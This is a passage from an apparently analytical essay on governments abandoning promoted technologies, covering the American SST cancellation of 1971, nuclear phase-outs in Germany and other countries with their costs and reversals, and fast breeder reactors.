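Both remedies for the noise made the SST a worse investment, because the ban closed routes and the quieter engines reduced the plane's payload. Hugh Scott, the Republican leader in the Senate and a supporter of the plane, later told Bell that concessions to environmental complaints had damaged its economics. The hazard and the cost therefore can't be fully separated as reasons for the programme's end, since part of the cost came from reducing the hazard.

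### The votes

Congress supported the SST for a decade, then changed its mind within about a year. Voteview, a database of congressional votes, records the main decisions.

| Date | Chamber | For the SST | Against | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Senate | 58 | 22 | Funding continues |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 41 | 52 | Senate strikes out $289.9 million |
| 8 December 1970 | House | 213 | 174 | House declines to accept the Senate's cut |
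| 18 March 1971 | House | 204 | 215 | House ends funding |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 46 | 51 | Senate refuses to restore it |
| 12 May 1971 | House | 201 | 195 | House tries to revive the programme |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 37 | 58 | Senate rejects the revival |

In 1970 Boeing was at last ready to build its fixed-wing prototypes, so the administration's funding request rose from $96 million to $290 million while the Vietnam War was straining the budget. The environmental movement had also become a political force. The first Earth Day, a nationwide series of teach-ins on 22 April, fell in the middle of many primary campaigns.

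After the two chambers disagreed in December, their negotiators settled on $210 million. Opponents in the Senate felt cheated and filibustered the bill. Supporters needed two-thirds of the votes to end the debate, but the U.S. Senate record shows that they lost twice, 43 to 48 and 42 to 44, short of even a simple majority. The bill also contained the whole Transportation Department's budget and would have expired with the old Congress in early January. The two sides agreed to fund the SST until the end of March and then vote on it separately, which let members reject the plane without holding up the rest of the department's money.

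That winter, unions and manufacturers that supported the airliner bought full-page advertisements promising 150,000 jobs. The Treasury Secretary, John Connally, predicted a gain of up to $22 billion in foreign trade over 20 years. The economist Milton Friedman called the government's arguments "demonstrable fallacies". Critics often objected that the trade figures left out the money American passengers would spend abroad.

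Supporters also said the government would recover its investment through royalties once Boeing had sold 300 aircraft. The day before the House voted, a Representative Brooks pointed out in the Congressional Record (1971) that the contract provided for this only if the plane met certain specifications, such as titanium construction.

Supporters' best argument was that Congress was being asked to pay for only two prototypes, which could not harm the atmosphere and whose 100 hours of test flights would help answer the environmental questions. But two aircraft could not have shown what a fleet of 500 would do to the stratosphere. Bell also notices a contradiction between counting on royalties and treating the tests as a safeguard, since cancelling the program over bad results would have meant giving up the royalties.

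On 18 March the House voted twice on the same amendment by Sidney Yates of Illinois. The first count was 217 to 204 according to Voteview, although some newspapers printed 218. The roll call that followed was 215 to 204. The first count used a new procedure that put each member's name on the record. Bell thinks this mattered because members could no longer support the SST quietly while seeming to oppose it. But the new procedure cannot explain the whole reversal, because the December vote that supporters won was also a recorded roll call.

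According to *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*, a Reuters dispatch in Papers Past from the day of the Senate vote, Nixon was reportedly telephoning wavering senators. He lost by five votes, though some accounts wrongly give the margin as one. Time's *How the SST Died* counts 17 Republicans who voted against him, more than a third of the party's senators.

William Magruder, who ran the programme, said afterwards that he saw no sign of private investors stepping in, according to The Press' *S.S.T. PROJECT LIKELY TO DIE AFTER SENATE VOTE* (1971). In May the House tried to redirect $85 million from closing the programme down to continuing it. The Senate refused by a much wider margin than in March. It then voted 92 to 3 to repay the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported.

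### Why members changed sides

To find out, Bell sent questionnaires early in 1974 to 395 current and former members of Congress, including everyone in his sample of votes who had changed position. Few people answered the first version, which had ten questions, so he sent a second with three. In all, 134 people replied, and 114 of them, or 29% of those he had asked, gave usable answers. Senators were more forthcoming than members of the House. Of the 51 people who had moved from support to opposition, 19 gave usable answers.

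Members of Congress who turned against the SST gave economic reasons more often than environmental ones, although members who had never changed sides mostly believed the environmentalists had played a crucial part. Patrick Caffery of Louisiana thought the SST was "too much money for something we didn't need". Senator Lee Metcalf of Montana believed research could solve the environmental problems, but doubted that the plane would ever make money. John Rhodes of Arizona, a Republican leader in the House, voted against it but hoped the country would build one eventually. Some did cite environmental worries, including Senator Birch Bayh of Indiana, who mentioned pollution, the sonic boom and noise along with misplaced priorities.

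Members drew opposite conclusions from the money already spent. G. William Whitehurst of Virginia switched from opposition to support because he thought it foolish to stop when the government had gone four-fifths of the way. Arkes and Blumer's students later reasoned much the same way about an imaginary plane. Other members saw the rising cost as a reason to stop spending. The economist Paul Samuelson had told senators in 1971 that if having wasted $800 million was a good reason to continue, having wasted $1.8 billion would soon be an even better one.

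Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental opponents could have won alone. This is probably true, but his survey is weak evidence for it. Only a minority of those he asked replied, three years after the votes, and politicians may prefer to remember themselves as careful with public money. The conclusion is also rather easy to reach because the votes were so close. Six members of the House or three senators could have reversed the March results by changing sides, so any argument that changed a handful of votes was necessary.

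Proxmire had been making the economic case since 1963 and had lost every time, but during 1970 the votes on his side rose from 22 to 52. The larger bill explains some of the increase. The environmental campaign was also new, and it presumably gave members who already disliked the cost a popular reason to vote against their president or party.

### The ozone dispute

An SST would have flown at about 65,000 feet, in the stratosphere, where the air mixes so slowly that exhaust can stay for one to three years. The stratosphere also holds most of the ozone, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer.

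When Congress voted, scientists disagreed about how serious the danger to ozone was. A 1970 study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tended to discount it, although the study recommended better measurements. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee in March 1971 that widespread use of SSTs could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research replied in the Senate that the loss of ozone would be about the same as that from moving from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, a mile higher, and that it would affect one American in 20,000, which was the same number of people as in McDonald's estimate.

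The most alarming prediction came too late to affect the result. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that 500 SSTs could destroy half the ozone within a year. The newspaper report that Bell cites appeared on 30 May 1971, eleven days after the Senate's last vote. The earlier debate had been mainly about water vapour, but Johnston was worried about nitrogen oxides from the engines. These destroy ozone without being used up, so a small quantity can do a lot of damage.

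Later research supported the concern about nitrogen oxides, though not Johnston's most extreme figure. A large Transportation Department study, which began after the cancellation, reported in the mid-1970s that the roughly 30 Concordes and Tu-144s then planned would have no detectable effect on the ozone layer. It also found that a fleet of several hundred larger aircraft could thin the layer noticeably unless engineers developed cleaner engines. The estimates changed repeatedly as chemists measured the reactions more accurately, and for a few years in the late 1970s some models predicted no ozone loss.

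Congress stopped the SST without knowing whether the plane would destroy the ozone layer, but some members let the uncertainty count against it. Senator William Spong of Virginia told Bell that where the arguments were inconclusive, he had decided to side with the environmentalists until somebody proved them wrong. The predicted harm had not yet been observed, and it would have fallen on people all over the world, most of whom would never have flown in an SST. The SST decision comes closer than the biological weapons decision to a sponsor giving up a technology because of what it might do to strangers, although that concern was only one of several motives.

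### Concorde and the Tu-144

Britain and France had the same evidence about noise and more discouraging evidence about cost, but they carried on with Concorde. Mary Goldring, an editor at the Economist, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have left the project years earlier if it had looked only at value for money. She said it stayed because it had signed a treaty with France, and because leaving would mean losing face and putting 60,000 people out of work.

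Concorde was a commercial failure. By Bell's figures, it burned more than six times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a full Boeing 747, the wide-bodied jet introduced in 1970. Pan American and Trans World Airlines dropped their options in 1973, leaving nine firm orders, all from the British and French state airlines, which had little choice. The factories built 16 production aircraft, and the two governments wrote off billions in development costs. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 until 2003. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed all 109 people on board and several on the ground, but the airlines resumed Concorde flights the following year.

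The Tu-144 flew first, on the last day of 1968, and did even worse. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, carried passengers on it for only seven months, in 1977 and 1978, and withdrew it soon after another crashed on a test flight.

In the American case, the fourth step of the pessimistic argument failed. The United States dropped out while its rivals were ahead of it and still spending. Supporters of the SST cited the race, which persuaded some members of Congress to switch to supporting the plane, but too few. Opponents could reply that the race was not worth winning. Samuelson called Concorde a lemon, and Boeing's 747 already did most of the job at a far lower cost, which made it a substitute in the sense that matters here.

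Comparing the SST with Concorde also suggests that timing matters. *American Heritage* suggests the arguments for the SST might have prevailed if the project had been further along, with more money and jobs at stake. Boeing had not finished a prototype by 1971, while Concorde had been flying for two years. Britain also could not leave the Concorde project without breaking an agreement with France, whereas Congress could stop the SST by not renewing its funding.

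### Supersonic flight over land since 1971

In January 1972 Nixon approved the Space Shuttle, which gave the aerospace companies another large government project. Congress's decision on the supersonic airliner lasted, but the government stayed interested in the idea and paid for most of the research on a High Speed Civil Transport in the 1990s. Boeing gave that up too, because it could not get ticket prices down to what ordinary passengers would pay.

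The FAA's ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect in 1973. It applied to foreign aircraft too, so Concorde had to stay below the speed of sound until it reached the ocean. Some members of Congress wanted to go further, and in 1976 Yates proposed barring the FAA from using its funds to handle Concorde flights. The League of Conservation Voters' *1976 Scorecard Vote* (1976) says this would in effect have kept the plane out of the country. Concorde began flying to Washington in 1976 and to New York in 1977.

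On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an order that told the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and to prepare noise standards in its place. These would regulate the noise that reaches the ground instead of the aircraft's speed. That October NASA made the first flight of the X-59, a research aircraft with a long, thin nose that is meant to turn the boom into a soft thump. The order would help private companies that want to build supersonic airliners, but it did not restart a government programme.

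## Countries that turned away from nuclear power

Closing working nuclear power stations is harder than it was for Congress to abandon the American supersonic airliner, which had never carried a passenger, because people already depend on the electricity. Germany got roughly a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before 2011 and shut its last reactors in April 2023. Austria, Sweden, Italy, Belgium and Taiwan also decided to give up nuclear power, though some of them have since reversed that decision.

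All six governments had promoted nuclear power, but electricity companies owned the reactors, and some of those companies had private shareholders. Closing a plant could therefore cost a government less than writing off its own project, unless a court ordered it to pay compensation. Military value was hardly a factor, since none of the six countries has nuclear weapons.

### German enthusiasm and the first protests

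West Germany set up a ministry for atomic affairs in 1955. Its Atomic Energy Act, in force from 1960, listed promoting nuclear power among its purposes. The left supported nuclear power as keenly as the right. According to Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power*, the Social Democrats and the campaigners against nuclear weapons hoped that civilian reactors would provide clean, risk-free energy and perhaps one day eliminate energy bills. The utilities were more cautious because they had plenty of coal, so the federal government helped pay for the first demonstration plants and took on much of the risk.

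A research reactor near Munich started up in 1957, and in 1961 a small plant at Kahl in Bavaria became the first in West Germany to produce power for civilian use. The 1973 oil crisis made nuclear power seem urgent, and in 1974 the government planned to have at least 45,000 megawatts of capacity by 1985, about twice as much as the country ever built.

By then, opposition had begun in the wine-growing south-west. Farmers near the village of Wyhl feared that vapour from a planned reactor's cooling towers would change the local climate and spoil their grapes. In February 1975 protesters occupied the site. The police cleared it, but a few days later thousands more people retook it and held it for months, and the utility never built the plant. Opponents also objected that Germany had nowhere safe to store spent fuel, according to DW's *Germany's love-hate relationship with nuclear*. At Brokdorf,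 in the north, thousands of protesters clashed with the police, but the owners finished that reactor and started it in October 1986.

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive fallout over much of Germany. West Germany's conservative government closed no nuclear power stations in response, and the country's last new reactor began operating in 1989. But the disaster turned the Social Democrats, one of the two main parties, against nuclear power, which they had promoted in office. In August 1986 they resolved to end its use within ten years. The Greens, a party that had grown partly out of anti-nuclear protests, already wanted the same. The Social Democrats were in a position to act on their resolution when they returned to government in 1998.

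### The agreement of 2000

The Social Democrats and Greens formed a government in 1998. They could not simply order the reactors to close, because the operating licences had no expiry date and the owners might have claimed enormous compensation. They negotiated instead, and in June 2000 reached an agreement with the utilities:

1. Each reactor received an allowance of electricity that it could still generate, based on a working life of 32 years.
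2. The owners could transfer allowances between plants, for example by closing an old reactor early and running a newer one for longer.
3. Nobody could build a new nuclear power station.
4. The government promised not to obstruct the plants while they used up their allowances.

On this schedule the last reactor would close in about 2022. Parliament put the agreement into law in 2002 and removed the promotion of nuclear power from the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act. The owners shut two plants, Stade in 2003 and Obrigheim in 2005.

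The long timetable kept the immediate cost low because the companies could keep earning money from plants they had already paid for. It also gave the government time to find a substitute. Rainer Baake, who helped design the phase-out, said in *Q&A* (Appunn, 2023) that the government created its Renewable Energy Act in 2000 to prevent a return to fossil fuels. The act guaranteed payments to producers of wind and solar power, and the renewable share of German electricity consumption rose from 6% in 2000 to 46% in 2020. But later governments can change a long timetable, as one did in 2010.

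### Merkel's extension and reversal

Angela Merkel, a conservative and a physicist by training, became chancellor in 2005. She first governed with the Social Democrats, who would not reconsider how long the reactors should run. After the 2009 election she formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, a business-friendly party that, like her, wanted to keep the reactors running longer. In 2010 the new coalition extended the operating lives of seven reactors by eight years and those of the other ten by 14 years.

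Merkel described nuclear power as a bridge until renewable energy could take over. The extension did not lift the ban on new plants, and the existing ones would still have closed, some in the 2030s, so she disagreed with her predecessors mainly about the date. The government also expected to gain from the deal through a new tax on nuclear fuel, which would have taken a large part of the extra profits. The Climate Bridge's *Germany's Nuclear Phaseout* reports that about 40,000 people protested in Berlin.

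On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Around 120,000 people had to leave their homes, according to Oeko-Institut's *A twilight technology*. Three days after the earthquake, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of German reactors' operating lives. Germany's oldest reactors were taken offline for what was supposed to be three months, but they never restarted. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted by 513 to 79 to close the remaining nine reactors by the end of 2022.

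German reactors were no more dangerous in June than they had been in February. The government's Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that they were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. Merkel told parliament that her view of the risk had changed. She had accepted the small remaining chance of a disaster because she believed one would not happen in an advanced country with high safety standards, and one had just happened in Japan. Her change of view was reasonable, because an accident that engineers had considered almost impossible gives reason to doubt their estimates, including those for plants elsewhere.

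Angela Merkel also faced an election on 27 March 2011 in Baden-Württemberg, a rich southern state with four reactors that her party had governed for nearly six decades. Newspapers published minutes of a meeting at which her economics minister seemed to tell industrialists that the sudden suspension was partly due to the coming elections. He said the minutes misquoted him. An estimated 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany in the days and weeks after the Fukushima accident. Merkel's party still lost Baden-Württemberg to a coalition led by the Greens, and she went ahead with the closures.

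Merkel's fear of the voters is hard to separate from her fear of an accident, because the voters were afraid of an accident too. She probably reversed course so quickly because it was easy to do. The extension had been law for only three months, so the utilities had barely begun to invest in response. The opposition parties already supported closure and could hardly attack her for it. She also did not have to design a phase-out, because the earlier law had provided a date, a method and nine years of planning.

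### Compensation and the last three reactors

The closures fit the first two steps of the pessimistic argument less closely than one might expect. Nuclear plants employed people and earned money, but coal had the stronger political base. Appunn points out that several German states had mined coal for 200 years and that the industry had a large, influential and often proud workforce, while nuclear power was relatively new. This helps to explain why Germany gave up nuclear power first and gave itself until 2038 to stop burning coal.

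The four big utilities objected to the 2011 law. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld it, but ruled that the state owed compensation for some electricity allowances that the companies could no longer use and for money they had spent because of the extension. In September 2020 the same court rejected parliament's first attempt at a compensation rule. RWE (2021), one of the four, welcomed a settlement the following March, ten years after the accident.

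The government agreed to pay four energy companies €2.428 billion. According to Clean Energy Wire, the Swedish state company Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. About €2.3 billion of the total was for unused electricity allowances. The companies also recovered more than €6 billion in fuel tax, which the court had struck down in 2017. But they paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took over responsibility for storing their radioactive waste.

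After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Russian gas stopped arriving in Germany and electricity prices rose. Three German reactors were due to close that December, but the Free Democrats, who governed with the Social Democrats and Greens, wanted to keep them running. The reactors could replace only a small part of the gas, because most of it was used to heat buildings and supply industry. However, a government study concluded that running them a little longer could help the grid through the winter. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let them run for about three more months.

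Shortly before Germany closed its last three nuclear plants, about two-thirds of Germans opposed the shutdown, but the operators refused to keep the plants running. They had cancelled contracts, moved staff to other work and run short of fuel, and they expected difficulty renewing licences. They disconnected Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 on 15 April 2023. By then, preparations for the shutdown had made it hard to reverse, whereas the pessimistic argument describes momentum towards keeping a technology in use.

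### What the phase-out cost

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the reactor closures between 2011 and 2017. Germany was also building wind and solar power during those years, and the price of coal was falling, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. They trained a machine learning model to predict each power station's hourly output from demand, weather, fuel prices and similar conditions. They then ran the model once with the reactors closed and once as if they had stayed open, and took the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

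Nuclear output was lower by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Hard-coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Wholesale electricity prices rose by 3.9%. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year.

Deaths accounted for more than 70% of the estimated cost of the phase-out. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles, and the extra pollution killed an estimated 1,100 or more people a year. At $7.9 million per death, that comes to $8.7 billion a year. The phase-out also added 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or another $1.8 billion at $50 a tonne.

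The death count is much less certain than the amount of coal burned. Jarvis and colleagues checked their estimate using readings from air pollution monitors near the plants and got $4.3 billion a year, or about 540 deaths at the same value per death. They describe the two results as remarkably consistent, though one is twice the other. They prefer the higher number because it covers more pollutants and better accounts for how pollution spreads. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), extended the data to 2019 and lowered the estimated yearly cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

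In return, Germany avoided some risk of a nuclear accident. The working paper cites estimates of Fukushima's cost that run from $330 billion to $750 billion. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for roughly 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents of that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate ten reactors would have one such accident in about 700 years, and even at $750 billion each, avoiding them would be worth only about $1 billion a year. This estimate is crude, because two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate and German plants may have been safer or less safe than average. It also leaves out the cost of storing more waste. But the accident risk would have to be several times greater for the benefits to match even the low end of the published range for the phase-out's cost.

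Defenders of the phase-out mostly dispute the comparison. *10 years after Fukushima* (Graichen and Hein, 2021), a briefing from the think tank Agora Energiewende, notes that nuclear generation fell by 76 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2020 while renewable generation grew by 150, enough to replace the lost electricity about twice over. Power-sector emissions did not rise. *Nuclear and Coal Phaseout*, from Austria's climate ministry (BMK), makes a similar point about fossil fuels.

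These figures are consistent with the cost estimate. If Germany had kept its reactors while building the same wind and solar plants, it could have burned less coal, and Graichen and Hein accept that emissions would then have fallen sooner. They argue more convincingly that Germany might not have built so many renewables without the phase-out. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* goes further and credits the phase-out with helping to make clean technology cheaper worldwide.

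Jarvis and colleagues had tested the possibility that the phase-out increased renewable power. After 2011 the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity, a difference of roughly 30 terawatt-hours. In their model, fossil fuels still replaced much of the nuclear output even if Germany would have had that much less renewable power by 2017 without the phase-out. For renewables to have fully offset the loss by 2020, the phase-out would have had to cause about half of their growth since 2010. That seems too much to attribute to the 2011 decision, because the guaranteed payments for wind and solar power dated from 2000. An effect that large is more plausible for the whole policy since 2000, when the same politicians introduced both the nuclear phase-out and the payments.

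Another reply is that the European Union limits total carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and sells permits, so if Germany emits more, somebody else in the system has to emit less. This applies only to carbon dioxide and does not help the people who breathe the smoke from a German coal plant.

Other estimates are further apart. WePlanet, a campaign group, claims in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the phase-out had caused 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide emissions and 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026. Jan Emblemsvåg's *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (2024) concluded that Germany would have spent less and emitted less if it had kept its reactors and built more from 2002. Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues disputed this in *Critical response to the scientific article*. Whether Germany should have built new reactors is a separate question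 from whether it should have kept its existing ones, because keeping a reactor is cheap and building one in Europe has been very expensive.

Germany's final nuclear closures seem to have done less harm than the earlier ones. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* on the first year afterwards reports that German coal power fell to its lowest level in more than half a century, partly because of new renewables and weak demand from industry.

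The companies that lost the reactors recovered some of the lost profit through their other plants. The working paper estimates that annual operating profits fell by $1.6 billion for nuclear power, but rose by $0.4 billion at plants burning lignite (soft brown coal) and by $0.3 billion at those burning hard coal. The nuclear companies owned many of these coal plants, which may have softened their opposition to the phase-out. People living near coal plants were harmed most, but they couldn't easily have known it. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests this is one reason 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out in 2015. Doctors can't trace a patient's heart disease to a particular chimney, whereas a nuclear accident is visible and everyone knows its cause.

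Germany closed profitable, working nuclear plants because they might harm bystanders. This is a counterexample to the second version of the pessimistic argument, on which sponsors never do so. The closures probably harmed other bystanders, so the case is better evidence that a government can abandon a technology it promoted than that it will abandon the right one.

### Votes in Austria, Sweden, Italy and Taiwan

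Austria gave up nuclear power before the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Its government had promoted a power station at Zwentendorf on the Danube, and by 1978 the plant was complete and ready for fuel. As protests grew, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who wanted to open the plant, called a referendum he expected to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the plant, by a margin of about 30,000 votes. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives who did not object to nuclear power may have voted no to remove him. Parliament banned nuclear power stations that December. Kreisky stayed on and won the next election with a larger majority.

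Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant is one of the clearest exceptions to the argument that sunk costs keep governments from abandoning a technology. The country gave up the plant after its state-dominated electricity industry had paid for it and needed only to load the fuel. This was easier for Austria than for most countries because dams in the Alps supplied much of its electricity and it had no other nuclear power plant to close. It also built a coal plant nearby, at Dürnrohr.

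The accident at Three Mile Island came four months later, in March 1979, and led Sweden to hold its own referendum. Sweden had six reactors in operation and six more finished or under construction. The ballot, in March 1980, offered three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. Two of them, which together won 58% of the vote, allowed all twelve reactors to run for their working lives. The third, which won 39%, would have closed them within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the final date, and in the meantime Sweden doubled its fleet. It closed two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005, and compensated the owner. The owners of four others shut them between 2015 and 2020, mainly because electricity was cheap and a special tax made the old reactors unprofitable.

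Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in November 1987, the year after Chernobyl. The questions were narrow, such as whether the government could impose a site on an unwilling town, but large majorities took the anti-nuclear side on each, and by 1990 the government had closed the country's last plants. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new ones. A second referendum happened to fall in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, and 94% of those who voted rejected the plan.

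Taiwan has frequent earthquakes, and Fukushima strengthened an anti-nuclear movement that was already close to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The government stopped work on a nearly finished fourth plant in 2014. The DPP won power in 2016 and passed a law to end nuclear power by 2025. Voters repealed the deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the government met it anyway by letting each reactor's 40-year licence run out. The last reactor, at Maanshan, closed on 17 May 2025. That August, 4.3 million people voted to restart it if it proved safe, and 1.5 million voted against. The proposal failed because it needed the support of a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million people.

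In four of these five countries, counting Germany, an accident abroad came shortly before an important decision, but the same accidents did not end programmes elsewhere. France went on building reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Ukraine kept an undamaged reactor at Chernobyl running until 2000 because it needed the electricity, and Japan has restarted more than a dozen reactors since Fukushima. An accident seems to end a programme only where opponents have already organised and can force a decision, such as through a referendum or a place in a coalition.

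Rivalry between countries was also weaker than it is with weapons. French reactors did not threaten Italy, which could buy their electricity. The fourth step of the pessimistic argument hardly applies when a country can import a technology's benefits from neighbours that kept it.

### American utilities stop ordering reactors

Utilities in the United States stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, although the country never decided to end nuclear power. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only 13 from 1975 through 1978, and then none for roughly three decades. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s.

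AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the US turn away from nuclear power to a "regulatory ratchet", in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept adding rules until new plants became uneconomic. Orders collapsed in 1975, just after Congress had split the Atomic Energy Commission's promoting and regulating roles. The change of regulator probably does not explain the collapse, because utilities had begun to cancel and postpone reactors during 1974, before the NRC existed, and the NRC's staff and rules came largely from the old Commission.

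Slower growth in American electricity demand better explains the timing. Demand had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and utilities had ordered power stations expecting this to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand stood still for a year and then grew at less than half the old rate. Interest rates also rose, which hurt nuclear plants in particular because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity. Utilities cancelled and postponed coal plants at this time too, which nuclear regulation can't explain.

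Weak demand does not explain why coal recovered and nuclear power did not. The reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times as much as their owners had estimated. Regulation was part of the reason. A 1971 court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced the Atomic Energy Commission to review the environmental effects of each reactor, and builders had to redo finished work when safety rules changed. Poor management and a lack of standard designs also raised costs, and nobody has clearly established how much each factor contributed.

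Three Mile Island came too late to have caused the fall in orders. Utilities had cancelled some 40 reactors by then, and no one had ordered one since the previous year. The accident did make matters worse for plants under construction, because the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then required expensive changes. Utilities cancelled another 51 reactors between 1980 and 1984. Many of these were in trouble anyway. A group of public utilities in Washington State, for example, abandoned two half-built reactors in 1982 after costs had multiplied and forecasts of demand had fallen, and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the next year.

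One plant, Shoreham on Long Island, closed because of the Three Mile Island accident. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plans for evacuating the area around each reactor. The county around Shoreham decided that nobody could evacuate the island safely and refused to take part in the planning. In 1989 New York State reached a deal to close the finished plant, which had cost about $6 billion and had never sold electricity commercially. Customers paid most of that cost through their electricity bills.

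Shoreham resembles Zwentendorf, but a state and a county made the decision, while the federal government, which had promoted nuclear power, kept supporting it throughout. The American collapse is therefore weak evidence of whether a sponsor will abandon something dangerous. It does show that a sponsor's support may not be enough when the customers who have to pay for the product no longer want it.

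### How many of the decisions lasted

Of the six countries that decided to stop, only Austria and Germany have clearly kept to it.

| Country | Decision to stop | Reactors closed since | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Referendum, 1978 | One, before it had started | Ban still in force |
| Sweden | Referendum, 1980 | Six of twelve | Six running, with state loans on offer for new ones |
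| Italy | Referendum, 1987 | All that remained | None running, but the government wants new ones |
| Germany | Agreement of 2000, law of 2011 | All nineteen | None running and no plan to restart |
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Five of seven | Phase-out repealed, two running until 2035 |
| Taiwan | Law of 2017 | All six | None running, restart under study |

Sweden's last reactor was supposed to close in 2010. That year, parliament voted 174 to 172 to let owners replace old reactors with new ones. In 2025, parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new reactors, so the Swedish government is sponsoring nuclear power again.

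Belgium's 2003 law limited each reactor to 40 years of operation and would have closed the last in 2025. After the invasion of Ukraine, the government decided to keep two reactors running for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8. Two of the older reactors still closed later that year. Their owner, the French company Engie, had prepared for closure and did not want to reverse its plans.

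In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill in 2025 to allow new kinds of reactor, despite two referendums that had gone against nuclear power. Taiwan's state power company concluded the same year that restarting the Maanshan nuclear plant was feasible, and began a safety inspection that it expected to take up to two years.

The reversals had similar causes. Gas became expensive and unreliable after 2022, governments wanted electricity without carbon emissions, and the Chernobyl accident was decades in the past. The United States has also turned back toward nuclear power. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner is now preparing to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

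Changing the law is much easier than restoring nuclear generation. Sweden has not begun building a new reactor in the sixteen years since it allowed them, and Italy has had none running since 1990. Germany has gone furthest in abandoning nuclear power, because it has started demolishing its plants. Friedrich Merz called the last closures a "black day for Germany" when he led the opposition, but he has not reopened a plant since becoming chancellor in May 2025. The companies that would have to run the reactors still oppose reopening them, mainly because of the cost, according to Agora Energiewende.

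## Fast breeder reactors in the United States, France, Germany and Japan

Many governments that built ordinary nuclear power stations in the 1950s and 1960s expected uranium to run short and planned to move on to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India all started breeder programmes. In 1976 André Giraud, head of France's Atomic Energy Commission, forecast 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000 and 2,766 by 2025, but no breeder of the size he had in mind was running in 2000.

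The United States, Britain and Germany gave up their breeder programmes, while France and Japan closed their largest breeders but continued research. The tens of billions of dollars these governments had already spent did not stop them. But most of the reactors worked badly, and conventional reactors already produced cheaper electricity. Breeders are therefore a much weaker test of whether a government will give up a useful technology because it is dangerous.

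### How a breeder works

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A uranium-238 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron this way then decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. A reactor can therefore make fuel from uranium-238, which is about 140 times as abundant as uranium-235.

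Every uranium reactor makes some plutonium, but a conventional one makes only about 0.6 new fuel atoms for each one it uses. To make more fuel than it uses, a reactor needs one neutron from each fission to cause the next fission and, on average, more than one to make new fuel. Some neutrons also escape or get absorbed by other materials. Plutonium releases enough neutrons to cover all this if fast neutrons split it. A fast breeder can't use water as its coolant because neutrons slow down when they hit the hydrogen nuclei in water.

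Fast neutrons are less likely to split a nucleus, so the fuel has to be more concentrated. More than 20% of a breeder's core is fissile material, compared with 4% to 5% of the fuel in most conventional reactors. The core is small and produces intense heat. Designers cooled it with liquid sodium, which removes the heat without slowing the neutrons much. They surrounded the core with a "blanket" of uranium-238, which absorbs escaping neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium for new fuel.

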